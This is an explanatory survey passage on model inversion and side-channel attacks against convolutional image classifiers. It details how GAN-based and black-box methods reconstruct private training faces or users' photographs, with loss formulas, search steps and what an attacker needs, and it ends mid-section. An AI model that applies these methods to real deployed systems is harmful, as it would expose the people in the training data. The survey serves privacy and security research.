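# Model inversion and side-channel attacks on convolutional neural networks

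## What can leak from an image classifier, and what must an attacker see?

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed set of classes, such as matching a face to a name or a skin photograph to a diagnosis. Convolutional neural networks have long been a standard way to build one, and they learn the task from labelled example pictures. Their owners often have reason to keep the network and its data private. The example pictures may show patients or customers, the network may have cost a lot to develop, and users may not want anyone else to see the photographs they submit.

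Two lines of research test that privacy. In model inversion, an attacker with some access to a trained network reconstructs the private data behind it, or recognisable features of that data. A side-channel attack uses observable effects of the computation, such as how long it takes, which parts of memory it touches, how much power the chip draws and what radio waves it gives off. The network under attack is called the target model. What an attacker can learn depends on which of the network's numbers, or which effects of computing them, they can observe.

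### From pixels to scores

A digital picture enters the network as a grid of numbers, three per pixel if the picture is in colour. Each layer of the network computes new numbers from those of the layer before.

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of learned numbers (weights), called a kernel or filter, across the picture. At each position it multiplies the weights by the pixel values beneath them, sums the products and adds one more learned number, the bias. A 3×3 kernel on a colour picture needs 27 multiplications per position. The sum tends to be large where the patch resembles the kernel's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. The sums for all positions form a feature map. A layer usually has many kernels, each producing its own feature map. The layer stays small because it uses the same weights at every position. With 32 such kernels, it has 864 weights and 32 biases.

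An activation function then transforms each sum. A common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear step like this, a stack of convolutions would be equivalent to a single linear operation. Pooling shrinks the feature maps. The most common kind, max pooling, divides each map into small windows, often 2×2, and keeps only the largest value in each. Most networks repeat this sequence several times, and the later layers respond to larger structures in the picture.

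Near the end come one or more fully connected layers, in which every unit computes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the previous layer. The last of them produces one number per class, the logit. Logits can take any value, so a final function, softmax, converts them into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i and pᵢ is its score. If a face recogniser for three people computes the logits 4, 2 and 0, the scores are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The label is the class with the highest score.

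A training algorithm sets the weights. It runs labelled pictures through the network, measures the error with a loss function and computes the gradient, which is how much the error would change with a small change in each weight. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. Once the owner puts the network to use, the weights normally stay the same for every picture.

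### Four secrets and two routes

The training data concerns people other than the network's owner. Deploying the weights without the photographs does not necessarily keep that data safe, because the weights depend on the photographs, and on some more than others. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey common in computer security), Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) use a definition of memorization that quantifies this dependence. Memorization is the probability that a network trained on the full dataset labels a given picture correctly, minus the same probability for a network trained without that picture. A large difference means that the network's answer depends heavily on that one example.

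A user's input is the picture, such as a medical scan, that someone submits to the trained network. It need not resemble any training picture, and an attacker who recovers it learns something about that user.

The architecture and the weights matter mainly to the model's owner. The architecture is the number, type, order and dimensions of the layers, and the weights are the learned numbers inside them, including biases. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) consider trained weights valuable intellectual property because training takes curated data, computing power and expertise. They add that companies increasingly install networks on cameras, drones and cars, so the weights are stored on devices that strangers may own.

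Adnan Siraj Rakin, a security researcher at Binghamton University, writes in the blog Computer Architecture Today that most practical applications adapt a network from an existing pool, so extracting the architecture often amounts to recognising which network was used. He considers weight extraction harder, and expects attackers to settle for a copy that gives the same answers on the inputs they care about. An attacker who has both the architecture and the weights can run the whole model freely and then use it to attack the training data through model inversion.

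Information about these secrets can leak in two ways. An attacker can learn from the values the model computes, which include its labels, its scores and, for someone who holds a copy of the model, every intermediate value. An attacker can also learn from how the computation runs on a physical machine, regardless of what the model outputs.

### Access to the model

For the first route, the main distinction is between white-box and black-box access. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart drew it for commercial prediction services in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015). With white-box access, a customer can download a description of the model and run it. Black-box customers can only submit inputs and read the predictions, though they may choose each input based on earlier predictions.

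White-box access matters so much because it supplies gradients. A training algorithm uses gradients to work out how to change each weight, and an attacker can use the same calculation to work out how to change each pixel to raise a chosen score. A black-box attacker has to infer these changes from the scores or find another method. *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion* (Kahla and Chen, 2022) distinguishes a more restricted case, label-only access, in which the attacker sees only the top-scoring class. In the three-person example, the black-box attacker sees all three scores and can tell that the network ranks the second person above the third for this picture, while the label-only attacker sees only one name.

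Papers use "black-box" differently. *Unstoppable Attack* (2023) also applies the term to an attacker who sees only labels, so a "black-box" result can rest on much more or much less information than the term suggests. Real services also fall between releasing every class score and releasing only a label. Yang, Chang and Liang (2019), in *Adversarial Neural Network Inversion via Auxiliary Knowledge Alignment*, observe that a classifier with thousands of classes may sensibly release only its top five or ten.

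Wen and colleagues classify attacks by the attacker's knowledge of the training data as well as by access to the model. The attacker may know nothing about the data, have pictures of a similar kind, or have pictures from the same distribution. Knowing that a network was trained on human faces counts as knowledge of a similar distribution, but an attacker who has other pictures of a specific person in the training set knows much more.

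### Positions for a side-channel attack

The second route depends on where the attacker can take measurements. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) distinguishes software side channels, which a program can observe, from hardware side channels such as power consumption and electromagnetic emissions. Four attacker positions recur within these two categories.

A remote timing attacker needs only a clock and a connection to the system. *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) describes such an attack on encryption, in which an eavesdropper records the messages a system receives and times each reply. Each query gives the attacker one measurement, which includes any delay the connection adds. Kocher estimates that the number of measurements needed grows roughly with the square of the timing noise. If 1,000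 are enough when the running time has a standard deviation of 10 milliseconds, random delays with a standard deviation of one second raise the number to about 10 million. Researchers have nonetheless studied timing attacks on neural networks. *SoK* (2024), a survey of threats to systems that combine several AI components, cites a 2018 paper on stealing networks through timing side channels, and *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) cites another on timing as a threat to users' privacy.

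An attacker may be able to run a program on the same machine as the target, for example as another customer of a cloud service. The two programs compete for resources such as the cache, a small, fast memory beside the processor. By timing their own program's memory accesses, the attacker can find signs of what the target's program has recently used. Rakin lists cache timing, memory access patterns and switches between jobs on a graphics processor among the channels that researchers have exploited on shared machines, mainly to recover architectures.

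An attacker with physical access has the device in hand or within reach of a probe. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis (2026)* makes typical assumptions. The attacker may measure the device's power draw or overall emissions and feed it chosen inputs, but may not tamper with it or read out its memory, and does not know the architecture at the start. According to Qaiss and colleagues, however, most studies in this tradition assume the attacker knows fully how the software or hardware implements the network. Physical access also allows timing measurements at close range. In *Leaky Nets*, Maji, Banerjee and Chandrakasan (2021) combined these with power measurements on microcontrollers to target both parameters and inputs.

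An attacker can receive a signal at a distance with an antenna, without touching the device. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) places the boundary between the near and far field of a radiating object at R = 2D²/λ, where D is the object's largest dimension and λ is the wavelength. For a source 30 centimetres long that radiates at one gigahertz, a wavelength of about 30 centimetres, the far field begins about 60 centimetres away.

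| Position | What the attacker measures | Secrets that researchers have reached from it | Named in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote timing | Time from query to answer | Architecture; information about a user's input | *SoK*; *No TPU Left Behind* |
| Sharing a machine | Traces in caches, memory and processor scheduling | Chiefly architecture | Computer Architecture Today |
| Physical access | Power draw, nearby emissions, precise timing | Architecture, weights, a user's input | Qaiss and colleagues; Maji and colleagues |
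| Reception at a distance | Radio emissions in the far field | Architecture | Horvath and colleagues |

An entry in the table means that someone has obtained at least part of the secret from some network on some device, not that the position yields that secret in general. The third column does not include training data, but the boundary is not absolute. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) uses power measurements to investigate whether a given example was in the training set.

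### Model inversion and its neighbours

That last goal, membership inference, is easy to confuse with model inversion. In membership inference, the attacker already has a picture and wants to know whether the owner used it for training, whereas in model inversion the attacker has no such picture and tries to produce one. Wen and colleagues describe the first as a decision problem and the second as a search problem. In model stealing by queries, the attacker submits many inputs and uses the answers to build a surrogate model, which copies the network's behaviour but is not a picture of anyone. The taxonomy of the US standards agency, NIST (2025), also lists data reconstruction, membership inference and model extraction separately. One attack can still help with another. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, note that a successful extraction can enable model inversion.

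The word "inversion" is ambiguous because the same method can be used to reconstruct a particular image or to produce a typical image of a class. Let F(x) be the list of scores that the target model computes for an image x. One way to invert F is to search for an image whose scores are as close as possible to some desired list, with a penalty for images that do not look natural. If the desired list is the one that the model computed for a particular user's photograph, the search tries to reconstruct that photograph. If the list has a 1 for a chosen class and 0 everywhere else, the search looks for a picture typical of that class, and in a face recogniser each class is a person.

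Yang and colleagues call the first task "data reconstruction" and the second "training class inference". Confusingly, Wen and colleagues use "data reconstruction" for recovering the training set, and *Label-only Model Inversion Attack* (2022) uses "model inversion" for rebuilding an input record from its scores. Plainer names are "input reconstruction" for recovering one submitted picture and "model inversion" for recovering training data or its recognisable features.

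To reconstruct an input from a model's outputs, an attacker needs the scores for the victim's own picture. The attacker may be able to get these, since Yang and colleagues mention people who post their scores from face-rating services on social media. For model inversion, the attacker needs only a target class and nothing from the victim at the time of the attack. But the result is a typical picture of the class, which is not necessarily one of the training pictures. Wen and colleagues report that some researchers therefore deny that model inversion is an ideal form of data reconstruction. This objection is stronger for a class such as "dog" than for a class that consists of a single person.

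### Where the two lines of work began

Side-channel analysis began in cryptography. Kocher's 1996 paper concerned encryption systems that raise a known number to a secret power. A simple program for this goes through the secret exponent bit by bit and performs an extra multiplication whenever the bit is 1. The time for that multiplication depends on the known number, so an attacker who has timed many runs can test each guess at a bit against the measurements. *Differential Power Analysis* (Kocher, Jaffe and Jun, 1999) used power consumption to find secret keys in tamper-resistant devices. In a neural network, the fixed secret weights correspond to the key, and the changing input images correspond to the messages. Researchers have since applied the cryptographers' methods to neural networks, especially correlation power analysis, which tests guesses at a secret value against measured power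 draw.

Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) coined the term "model inversion" in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, a study of models that predict the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from a patient's background and genetic markers. Researchers often published such models while keeping the patient records private. The attacker in the study knows a patient's stable dose and some background details, and wants to infer a genetic marker. The attacker runs the model with each possible value of the marker and weights each candidate by how common its values are and how well the predicted dose fits the real one. The attacker then guesses the marker value with the greatest total weight.

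This works because the marker has few possible values; one of the two genes in the study had only three combinations. A photograph has thousands of pixels, each with many possible values, so no attacker could try every combination. In a 2015 paper, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart replaced the exhaustive search with one guided by the model's confidence scores and applied it to face recognition.

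## How does model inversion turn a classifier into a source of faces?

The face-recognition attack that Fredrikson and colleagues published in 2015 searches for a picture that gets a high score for a chosen person. Their algorithm minimises a cost,

c(x) = 1 − p_y(x)

where x is the picture and p_y(x) is the target model's score for person y. The search starts from an image in which every pixel is zero. At each step the algorithm computes the gradient of the cost with respect to the pixels and moves each pixel a little in the direction that lowers the cost. It takes up to 5,000 steps and stops early if the cost has not improved for 100. The attacker supplies only the model and a label, such as the person's name.

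Fredrikson and colleagues tried the attack on three networks, none of them convolutional. The simplest was softmax regression, which has no hidden layer and computes each logit directly from the pixels. The second was a multilayer perceptron with one hidden layer of 3,000 units. The third was a stacked denoising autoencoder, whose two hidden layers compress the picture into 1,000 and then 300 numbers. All three learned to recognise 40 people from seven black-and-white photographs of each person, with 10,304 pixels per photograph.

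To test whether the reconstructions were recognisable, the researchers showed each one to paid online workers beside five photographs. The workers had to pick the matching person or answer that the person was not there. For softmax regression they were right in 75% of cases overall, and when the target was among the five they picked the right photograph up to 87% of the time. Guessing among the six answers would have been right just under 20% of the time. The workers did worse with the perceptron's faint outlines and the autoencoder's blurred faces, though still at least twice as well as guessing.

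Softmax regression has no hidden layer, which helps explain why it gave the clearest faces. The logit for person y is z_y = a_y · x + b_y, where a_y holds one weight per pixel. The gradient of that logit with respect to the image is a_y, so it stays the same as the search changes the image. Displayed as an image, a_y is a template that is bright where a bright pixel counts towards that person and dark where it counts against. The search in effect produces the difference between this template and those of the other 39 people. A network with hidden layers has no such template, because its gradient mixes the weights of many units and changes with the image.

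For the autoencoder, Fredrikson and colleagues searched over the compressed code in the first hidden layer instead of over pixels. At each step they decoded the candidate into a picture, removed noise, sharpened it and encoded it again, which made the final face much cleaner. Later attacks on deep networks also search over a short code that another network turns into a picture.

### Why pixel search fails on a deep convolutional network

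A colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, and almost every choice of those numbers looks like static. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) starts from the common assumption that natural images occupy a thin, curved surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pictures. Training fixes a classifier's scores for pictures on or near that surface but does little to constrain them elsewhere, and a search over pixels can leave the surface.

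An attacker can also easily raise a person's score without producing a recognisable face. For example, the gradient of the person's logit might have a magnitude of 0.01 at each of the 12,288 pixels, with signs that form no visible pattern. If the attacker moves each pixel by 5% of the brightness range in the direction of its gradient's sign, the logit rises by about 12,288 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 6.1. In a recogniser for three people whose logits start equal, this raises the target's score from 0.33 to 0.996. The changes are slight and look like noise, but their effects on the logit add up.

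Zhang, Jia and colleagues observed this failure in *The Secret Revealer* (2019) when they ran the 2015 attack on three deep face recognisers. The attack produced meaningless patterns, but the target networks classified all of them as the intended person. Such patterns are a kind of adversarial example, an input that produces a chosen output without the features a human would expect. A high score from the target model is therefore no evidence that an attacker has recovered a face.

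One remedy is to penalise pictures with unnatural statistics. *SoK*, the survey by Wen and colleagues, describes two such methods. DeepDream, designed for interpreting networks, penalises large pixel values and abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. DeepInversion adds a penalty for pictures whose feature maps differ in average and spread from the values stored in the network's batch normalisation layers. Many networks have these layers, which rescale feature maps using statistics from training. Neither method needs outside images, but smoothness and average statistics are general properties of pictures and carry little information about how the parts of a face fit together.

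### Searching only among plausible faces

Zhang and colleagues used public photographs to supply the missing knowledge of faces. Their attack uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator G turns a latent vector w, a short list of numbers, into an image. The discriminator D scores how real an image looks. Training adjusts D to tell photographs from generated images and adjusts G to make that harder, until G produces plausible faces for most choices of w. The photographs need no labels, and in the experiments none showed a person from the private training set.

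The attacker then keeps the generator fixed and looks for the latent vector whose face gets the highest score for the target person:

w* = arg min over w of [ −log P(y | G(w)) + λ · L_prior(w) ]

P(y | G(w)) is the target model's score for person y when the input is the generated image. The first term, the identity loss, is 0.69 when that score is 0.5 and 0.01 when it is 0.99. The second, the prior term, is large for images that look artificial, and λ sets its weight. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula as the general form of the leading attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the prior term is −D(G(w)), the discriminator's realism score with its sign reversed. They multiply the identity loss by 100, which puts the minimum at the same w as setting λ to 0.01.

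The search runs as follows:

1. The attacker draws a random latent vector w.
2. The generator turns w into a face, and the target model and the discriminator each score it.
3. The attacker computes the gradient of the objective backwards, through the target model to the pixels and then through the generator to w.
4. The attacker adjusts w slightly to lower the objective and returns to step 2, for 1,500 rounds in all.
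5. The attacker repeats the whole search from five random starting points and keeps the result with the lowest identity loss.

A generator that produces realistic faces can still be poorly suited to this search. If the target model processes the images from many latent vectors in nearly the same way, the attacker cannot use the scores to move from one vector to another. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a diversity term to the generator's training. For pairs of latent vectors, the term rewards a large difference between the target model's internal features for the two images, relative to the distance between the vectors. The drawback is that the generator's training then depends on one particular target model.

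They tested the attack on networks that had learned to recognise 1,000 people from 30,000 pictures in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The public images came from CelebA's pictures of other people. They measured attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that a separate classifier, called the evaluation model, assigns to the targeted person. Ho and colleagues dispute that this proves the reconstructions look like that person.

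| Target network | Pixel search | Public images only | Generative attack | Generative attack, target among the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0% | 0% | 28% | 53% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 44% | 72% |
| face.evoLVe | 0% | 0% | 46% | 76% |

In the "public images only" column, the attacker used a generator trained on the public photographs but did not use the target model. The generator produced realistic faces of the wrong people. The identity in the successful reconstructions must therefore have come from the target model, while the realism came from the public photographs.

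The attack did better when the attacker already had part of the victim's photograph. With the centre of the face masked out, accuracy rose to between 78% and 82%. Using public images alone gave 34% in that setting, so some of the increase came from what remained visible. The method also worked on a network that sorts chest X-rays into seven classes, where accuracy was 71%, against 14% for pixel search. An attack on that network succeeds if it produces an X-ray typical of a disease, which need not resemble any patient's scan.

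In the table, the attack succeeded least often against VGG16. Zhang and colleagues found more generally that more predictive models leaked more, and they offered a theorem to explain why. They define a model's predictive power as the average gain in the log of the correct label's score when the model can use the sensitive features, such as the pixels of the face, compared with when it cannot. The theorem states that if one model has at least as much predictive power as another for every label, the distribution of faces an attacker can infer from the first model is at least as close to the true one. It assumes the attacker already has a good estimate of how faces vary in general. It also concerns the best possible inference from a model, which a gradient search may not achieve.

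### Generators built for the attack, and one off the shelf

Most successors kept the two stages and changed either the generator or the search. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (Chen et al., 2021) introduced KEDMI, which changed how the generator learns. An ordinary GAN learns from public photographs alone, so its training doesn't favour the features the target model uses to tell people apart. In KEDMI, according to Wen and colleagues, the attacker first uses the target model to label the public photographs. None of the people in them are in the private set, so the labels misidentify them, but they show which features the model associates with each class. The discriminator then learns to predict these labels as well as to separate real images from generated ones, and the generator has to produce images with those features.

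KEDMI also searches for a distribution of faces. It adjusts a mean and a standard deviation for the latent vector, so the attacker can draw many different reconstructions of one person. A varied set covers more of what the training pictures had in common than a single image, which can capture only one pose and expression. In *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022) pursued the same goal with an objective that rewards both accuracy and diversity, and reported gains in accuracy, realism and diversity on faces and chest X-rays.

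PLG-MI, by Yuan and colleagues (2023), takes the use of labels further. For each target class, the attacker selects the public photographs that the target model scores highest for that class and gives them the class as a pseudo-label, which is used for training although it is not their true label. The attacker then trains a conditional GAN, whose generator receives a class label as well as a latent vector. Given the label for person y, the generator produces faces resembling the public photographs pseudo-labeled y, so the attacker does not have to search through every kind of face.

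KEDMI and PLG-MI tie the generator to one target model, so an attacker who turns to another model has to train again. *Plug & Play Attacks* (Struppek et al., 2022) uses one generator for many targets. The attacker downloads a copy of StyleGAN2, a GAN design for high-resolution images, that has already been trained on FFHQ, a public collection of face photographs. It produces images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. *Be Careful What You Smooth For* (2023), which uses the same attack, crops them to the central 800 by 800 pixels and shrinks the result to the 224 by 224 pixels that the target model takes as input.

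The attack first samples many latent vectors and keeps those whose faces already score well for the target person. Peng and colleagues kept the best 100 of 2,000. It then improves each vector by gradient steps. Finally, it makes several altered versions of each resulting image, runs them through the target model, and keeps the images with the highest average score. This guards against images that score highly only because of an exact arrangement of pixels, since small alterations would disrupt such a pattern but leave a real likeness intact.

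A generator's quality can matter more than its adaptation to the target. Peng and colleagues attacked the same VGG16 network with two methods, with the same later search improvements added to both. Zhang and colleagues' method with a StyleGAN generator reached 94% attack accuracy, while KEDMI with a DCGAN, an older and simpler design, reached 60%. The methods also differ in other respects, so the comparison does not isolate the generator's effect, but it suggests that some of the progress since 2019 came from advances in image generation unrelated to attacks.

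### When the gradient fades

*Plug & Play Attacks* also identified a weakness in the identity loss. The usual choice, −log p_y, is called cross-entropy. Writing it in terms of the logits shows how strongly it drives the search:

L = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

∂L/∂z_y = p_y − 1

At the start of the search, p_y is close to 0 and the gradient on the target logit is close to −1. The gradient is −0.5 when p_y = 0.5 and −0.01 when p_y = 0.99. The gradients on the other logits add up to 1 − p_y, so they shrink at the same rate. Backpropagation through the target model and the generator multiplies these gradients, so the adjustments to the latent vector shrink with them.

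This matters because a score of 0.99 does not mean that the likeness is complete. The score cannot exceed 1, but the logit has no upper limit. In the earlier example with logits 4, 2 and 0, the first person's score is 0.867. If the first logit rises to 10, the score rises only to 0.9996, although the image may have gained many more of the features that the network associates with that person. A search that uses cross-entropy slows down when only details remain to be improved.

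*Plug & Play Attacks* replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on distance in the Poincaré ball, a model of curved space in which distances grow without limit towards the boundary. The distance between two points u and v is

d(u, v) = arcosh( 1 + 2‖u − v‖² / ((1 − ‖u‖²)(1 − ‖v‖²)) )

Here u is the target model's normalised output and v is the desired output, which represents the target class as a point very close to the boundary. As u approaches v, the factors in the denominator become small and magnify the remaining difference, so the search still has a useful signal late in the process.

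Other attacks avoid the problem by optimizing logits directly. PLG-MI uses a max-margin loss, which raises the target class's logit and lowers the highest logit among the other classes. LOMMA, by Nguyen and colleagues (2023), uses a logit loss whose main term raises the target's logit.

| Loss | Formula | Gradient on the target logit | Gradient on the other logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p_y | p_y − 1 | pⱼ for each class j |
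| Max-margin | −z_y + max over j ≠ y of zⱼ | −1 | 1 for the strongest rival, 0 for the rest |
| Logit | −z_y | −1 | 0 |

A search that never slows down can also overfit to the peculiarities of one network. LOMMA counters this with augmented models, extra networks that the attacker trains to imitate the target model. The search has to find a face that scores well on all of them together. A face that scores well only because of accidents in the target model's weights is less likely to do so on the imitations than one that truly resembles the person. LOMMA doesn't change the generator, so an attacker can add it to older methods, as Peng and colleagues did for their comparison.

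IF-GMI, by Qiu and colleagues (2024), searches over the numbers passed between the generator's layers as well as the latent vector. A StyleGAN2 generator builds an image in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Searching over the latent vector alone limits the attacker to faces that the whole series can produce. Adjusting the numbers between layers also reaches faces that no latent vector would give, which helps when the victim looks unlike the people in the public photographs. But each added freedom brings the search closer to the unrestricted pixel search that produced noise, so the attacker has to balance a wider range of faces against the risk of noise. Both approaches remain in use. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) runs *Plug & Play Attacks* and IF-GMI with the same FFHQ generator, against 100 people each.

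### Why a limited generator makes a better search

The new losses preserve the size of the gradient, but its direction can still be poor. Peng and colleagues visualized the pixel gradients during an attack and found them very noisy with both cross-entropy and the Poincaré loss. They give a geometric explanation of how the attack can still succeed.

Let g be the gradient of the identity loss with respect to the pixels. Let J be the matrix that records how much each pixel of G(w) changes with each number in the latent vector. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to w is Jᵀg. If the attacker takes a small step of size η against it, the image changes by approximately

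−η J Jᵀ g

Whatever g is, this change is a combination of the columns of J, which are the directions in which the generator can alter the picture. One direction might widen the jaw and another might turn the head. The columns span the tangent space, the flat space that touches the manifold of generated images at the current face. Any part of g at right angles to this space has no effect on the change. For a picture of 64 by 64 pixels and 100 latent numbers, at most 100 independent directions out of 12,288 remain. Pixel search follows all of g, including the noise that the generator mostly filters out.

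Peng and colleagues measure how much of the gradient is useful with an alignment score, ‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖, where g is the gradient and P is the matrix that projects vectors orthogonally onto the tangent space. The score is the cosine of the angle between the gradient and that space, so it is 1 if the gradient lies within the space and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. Even a random vector scores about √(k/d), where k is the number of latent dimensions and d the number of pixel values. This is 0.090 for the small pictures (k = 100, d = 12,288) and 0.058 for pictures of 224 by 224 pixels with a StyleGAN that has 512 latent dimensions.

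The measured scores were only slightly above these baselines and stayed low throughout the search, even as the target model's score for the chosen person rose. Most of an ordinary classifier's gradient is therefore useless for changing one realistic face into another. Peng and colleagues inferred that a model whose gradients lie closer to the tangent space should be easier to invert.

To test this, they trained models with an objective that added a reward for gradient alignment to the usual classification loss. They could not know which generator an attacker would use, so they estimated the tangent space with part of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a very large, varied set of pictures. They fine-tuned a FaceNet recogniser for 100 people from CelebA this way, saved versions with different degrees of alignment, and attacked each with the logit loss and a StyleGAN generator.

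| Model | Alignment score in training | Accuracy on test photographs | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.175 | 96.5% | 77.9% |
| Aligned model A | 0.253 | 94.9% | 79.7% |
| Aligned model B | 0.339 | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| Aligned model C | 0.406 | 91.8% | 69.7% |

Models A and B support the hypothesis. Both were worse at recognising faces than the ordinary model, which should have made them leak less according to Zhang and colleagues, but both leaked slightly more. Model C had the best alignment and was the hardest to invert. Peng and colleagues attribute this to its lower accuracy, since aligned gradients are of little use to an attacker if the model has learned less about each person. They found the same rise and fall in leakage with another architecture, IR152.

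The effect is small, however. Alignment nearly doubled between the ordinary model and model B, while attack accuracy rose by less than three percentage points. Peng and colleagues ran only one attack per model because of the computation required, although each attack produced 100 images per person. Alignment and accuracy also changed together, so the experiment cannot fully separate them. A test at higher resolution would help, but at 224 by 224 pixels the matrix describing the tangent space is about 150 times larger, and they could not compute it for training.

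They also tested the idea in a more practical way, by improving the gradient during the attack and leaving the model unchanged. At each step their method, AlignMI, makes 50 variants of the current face and averages their gradients. Averaging tends to cancel noise that differs between variants and keep the directions that matter for the face. One version of the method adds random noise to the pixels. The other crops, flips or slightly rotates the face, and generally worked better. When added to *Plug & Play Attacks* on models trained with FaceScrub, another collection of celebrity faces, the second version raised attack accuracy from 82% to 94% for a ResNet-18 and from 71% to 84% for a ResNeSt-50. The alignment scores also rose.

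These gains are much larger than those in the retraining experiment, but they are less direct evidence for the geometric explanation. Averaging over crops and rotations also favours faces that score well under small alterations, which could help for reasons unrelated to the tangent space. The method was less reliable on small pictures. With KEDMI, it changed attack accuracy by about a point or less in most tests, and sometimes lowered it.

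### What the attacker needs

All these attacks require white-box access to the target model, or a surrogate model similar enough to use in its place. The attacker also has to know which output corresponds to the person whose face they want to reconstruct, and a blurred or partly covered photograph of that person helps.

The attacker needs public images of the same kind as the private ones, and their similarity to the private images seems to matter more than their number. When Zhang and colleagues cut the people in their public set from 1,000 to 100, attack accuracy fell by only 6 or 7 percentage points. When they took the public faces from PubFig83, where more people wear sunglasses, accuracy fell by more than 20 points. Rotating the faces to level the eyes and cropping out the background recovered much of the loss. Both results appear to come from the easier setting in which the attacker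 has the victim's photograph with the centre masked, so they may understate how much public images matter to an attacker who has no photograph of the victim.

Peng and colleagues' figures for attacks from nothing show larger differences. All their small-picture targets were trained on CelebA. Against VGG16, Zhang and colleagues' method with the LOMMA improvements reached 94% when the generator was also trained on CelebA, though on pictures of other people, and 73% when it was trained on FFHQ. KEDMI with the same improvements reached 60% and 26%, respectively. PLG-MI reached 89% against a FaceNet with public images from FFHQ, but only 32% with images from FaceScrub. The result therefore depends on which public face pictures the attacker uses, and their framing, image quality and mix of people may all affect it. Many published success rates come from experiments that split a single collection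 into private and public halves, which gives the attacker a closer match than a real attacker could count on.

Computing time has grown with the complexity of the target. In 2015, the search took an average of 1.4 seconds for softmax regression and roughly 11 to 22 minutes for the other two networks on an ordinary eight-core processor. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, timed Zhang and colleagues' attack on a VGG16 network that sorts pictures into ten everyday categories. On a machine with two Tesla P100 graphics processors, a design from 2016, a run with 5,000 iterations took 43,760 seconds, or about 12 hours. A run with 7,500 iterations and a stricter threshold for accepting images took 133,304 seconds, or about 37 hours. Each run produced ten images per class. An attacker who downloads a finished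 generator, as in *Plug & Play Attacks*, doesn't have to train one and only has to run the search. Averaging gradients as in AlignMI multiplies the search time by 1.5 to 3 for large pictures and by up to 18 for small ones.

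## How much can be reconstructed from outputs alone?

An attacker who can only query the target model cannot compute its gradients but can still learn from its outputs. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers developed four main methods: mapping the classifier's outputs back to inputs, searching with reinforcement learning, using predicted labels to find the centre of a class, and copying the model. They tested all four on 64 by 64 pixel images of faces and on networks that are now old. The success rates are therefore outdated, but the mechanisms still matter because newer attacks reuse them.

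### Running the classifier backwards

Yang and colleagues train a second network, the inversion model, to turn a list of scores back into a picture. The attacker collects auxiliary pictures of the right general kind, submits each one to the target model and records the scores. If F is the target model, H the inversion model and a an auxiliary picture, training minimises the average of

‖H(F(a)) − a‖²

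Softmax pushes the scores of unlikely classes towards zero, which makes the differences between them very small. The attacker therefore takes logarithms first, which recovers the logits up to an additive constant. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 0 give scores of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, whose logarithms are −0.14, −2.14 and −4.14, with the same gaps of 2 as the logits.

The attacker queries the victim model once for each auxiliary picture, and Yang and colleagues had 195,727 such pictures from CelebA. After that, the attacker still has to obtain each new list of the victim's scores, but inverting it takes a single pass through the inversion model and no further queries.

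The main target model recognised 530 people from FaceScrub, none of whom appeared in the auxiliary pictures. The inversion model still produced recognisable faces from the full list of scores, but it did badly when the auxiliary pictures showed animals and vehicles. In a test on handwritten digits, it rebuilt 5s, 6s, 7s and 9s fairly accurately, although its training set contained none of them.

A service may release only the highest few scores. An inversion model trained on full lists produces meaningless pictures from shortened ones, so Yang and colleagues shorten the training lists in the same way. With the top 10 of 530 scores, the faces were recognisable but generic. The model reconstructed a face photographed from the side as a frontal view when given 10 or 50 scores, and as a side view only when given 100. This is partly because the picture that minimises the squared error is the average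 of all the pictures that fit the scores, and more pictures fit a shorter list.

For model inversion, the attacker feeds in a list with a 1 for the target person and a 0 for everyone else. Yang and colleagues judged the resulting faces by eye and found them highly recognisable. Kahla and Chen later measured the method's attack accuracy at between 0.3% and 1.7% on three networks trained on CelebA. The method is much better suited to rebuilding a submitted picture than to producing a face from a name, because the scores for a submitted picture carry details of it.

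### Searching by trial and reward

Han, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks*, keep the generator of the white-box attacks and replace the gradient with reinforcement learning. In this kind of learning, a program called an agent tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. Their attack, RLB-MI, needs the target model's scores. The agent starts from a random latent vector s and proposes another, a. The search then moves to

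s′ = αs + (1 − α)a

The generator turns s′ and a into faces, the target model scores them, and the agent receives the reward

R = 2 log p_y(s′) + 2 log p_y(a) + 8 log max(ε, p_y(s′) − highest other score)

Here p_y is the score for the target person. The last term favours faces that the model does not confuse with anyone else, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm defined.

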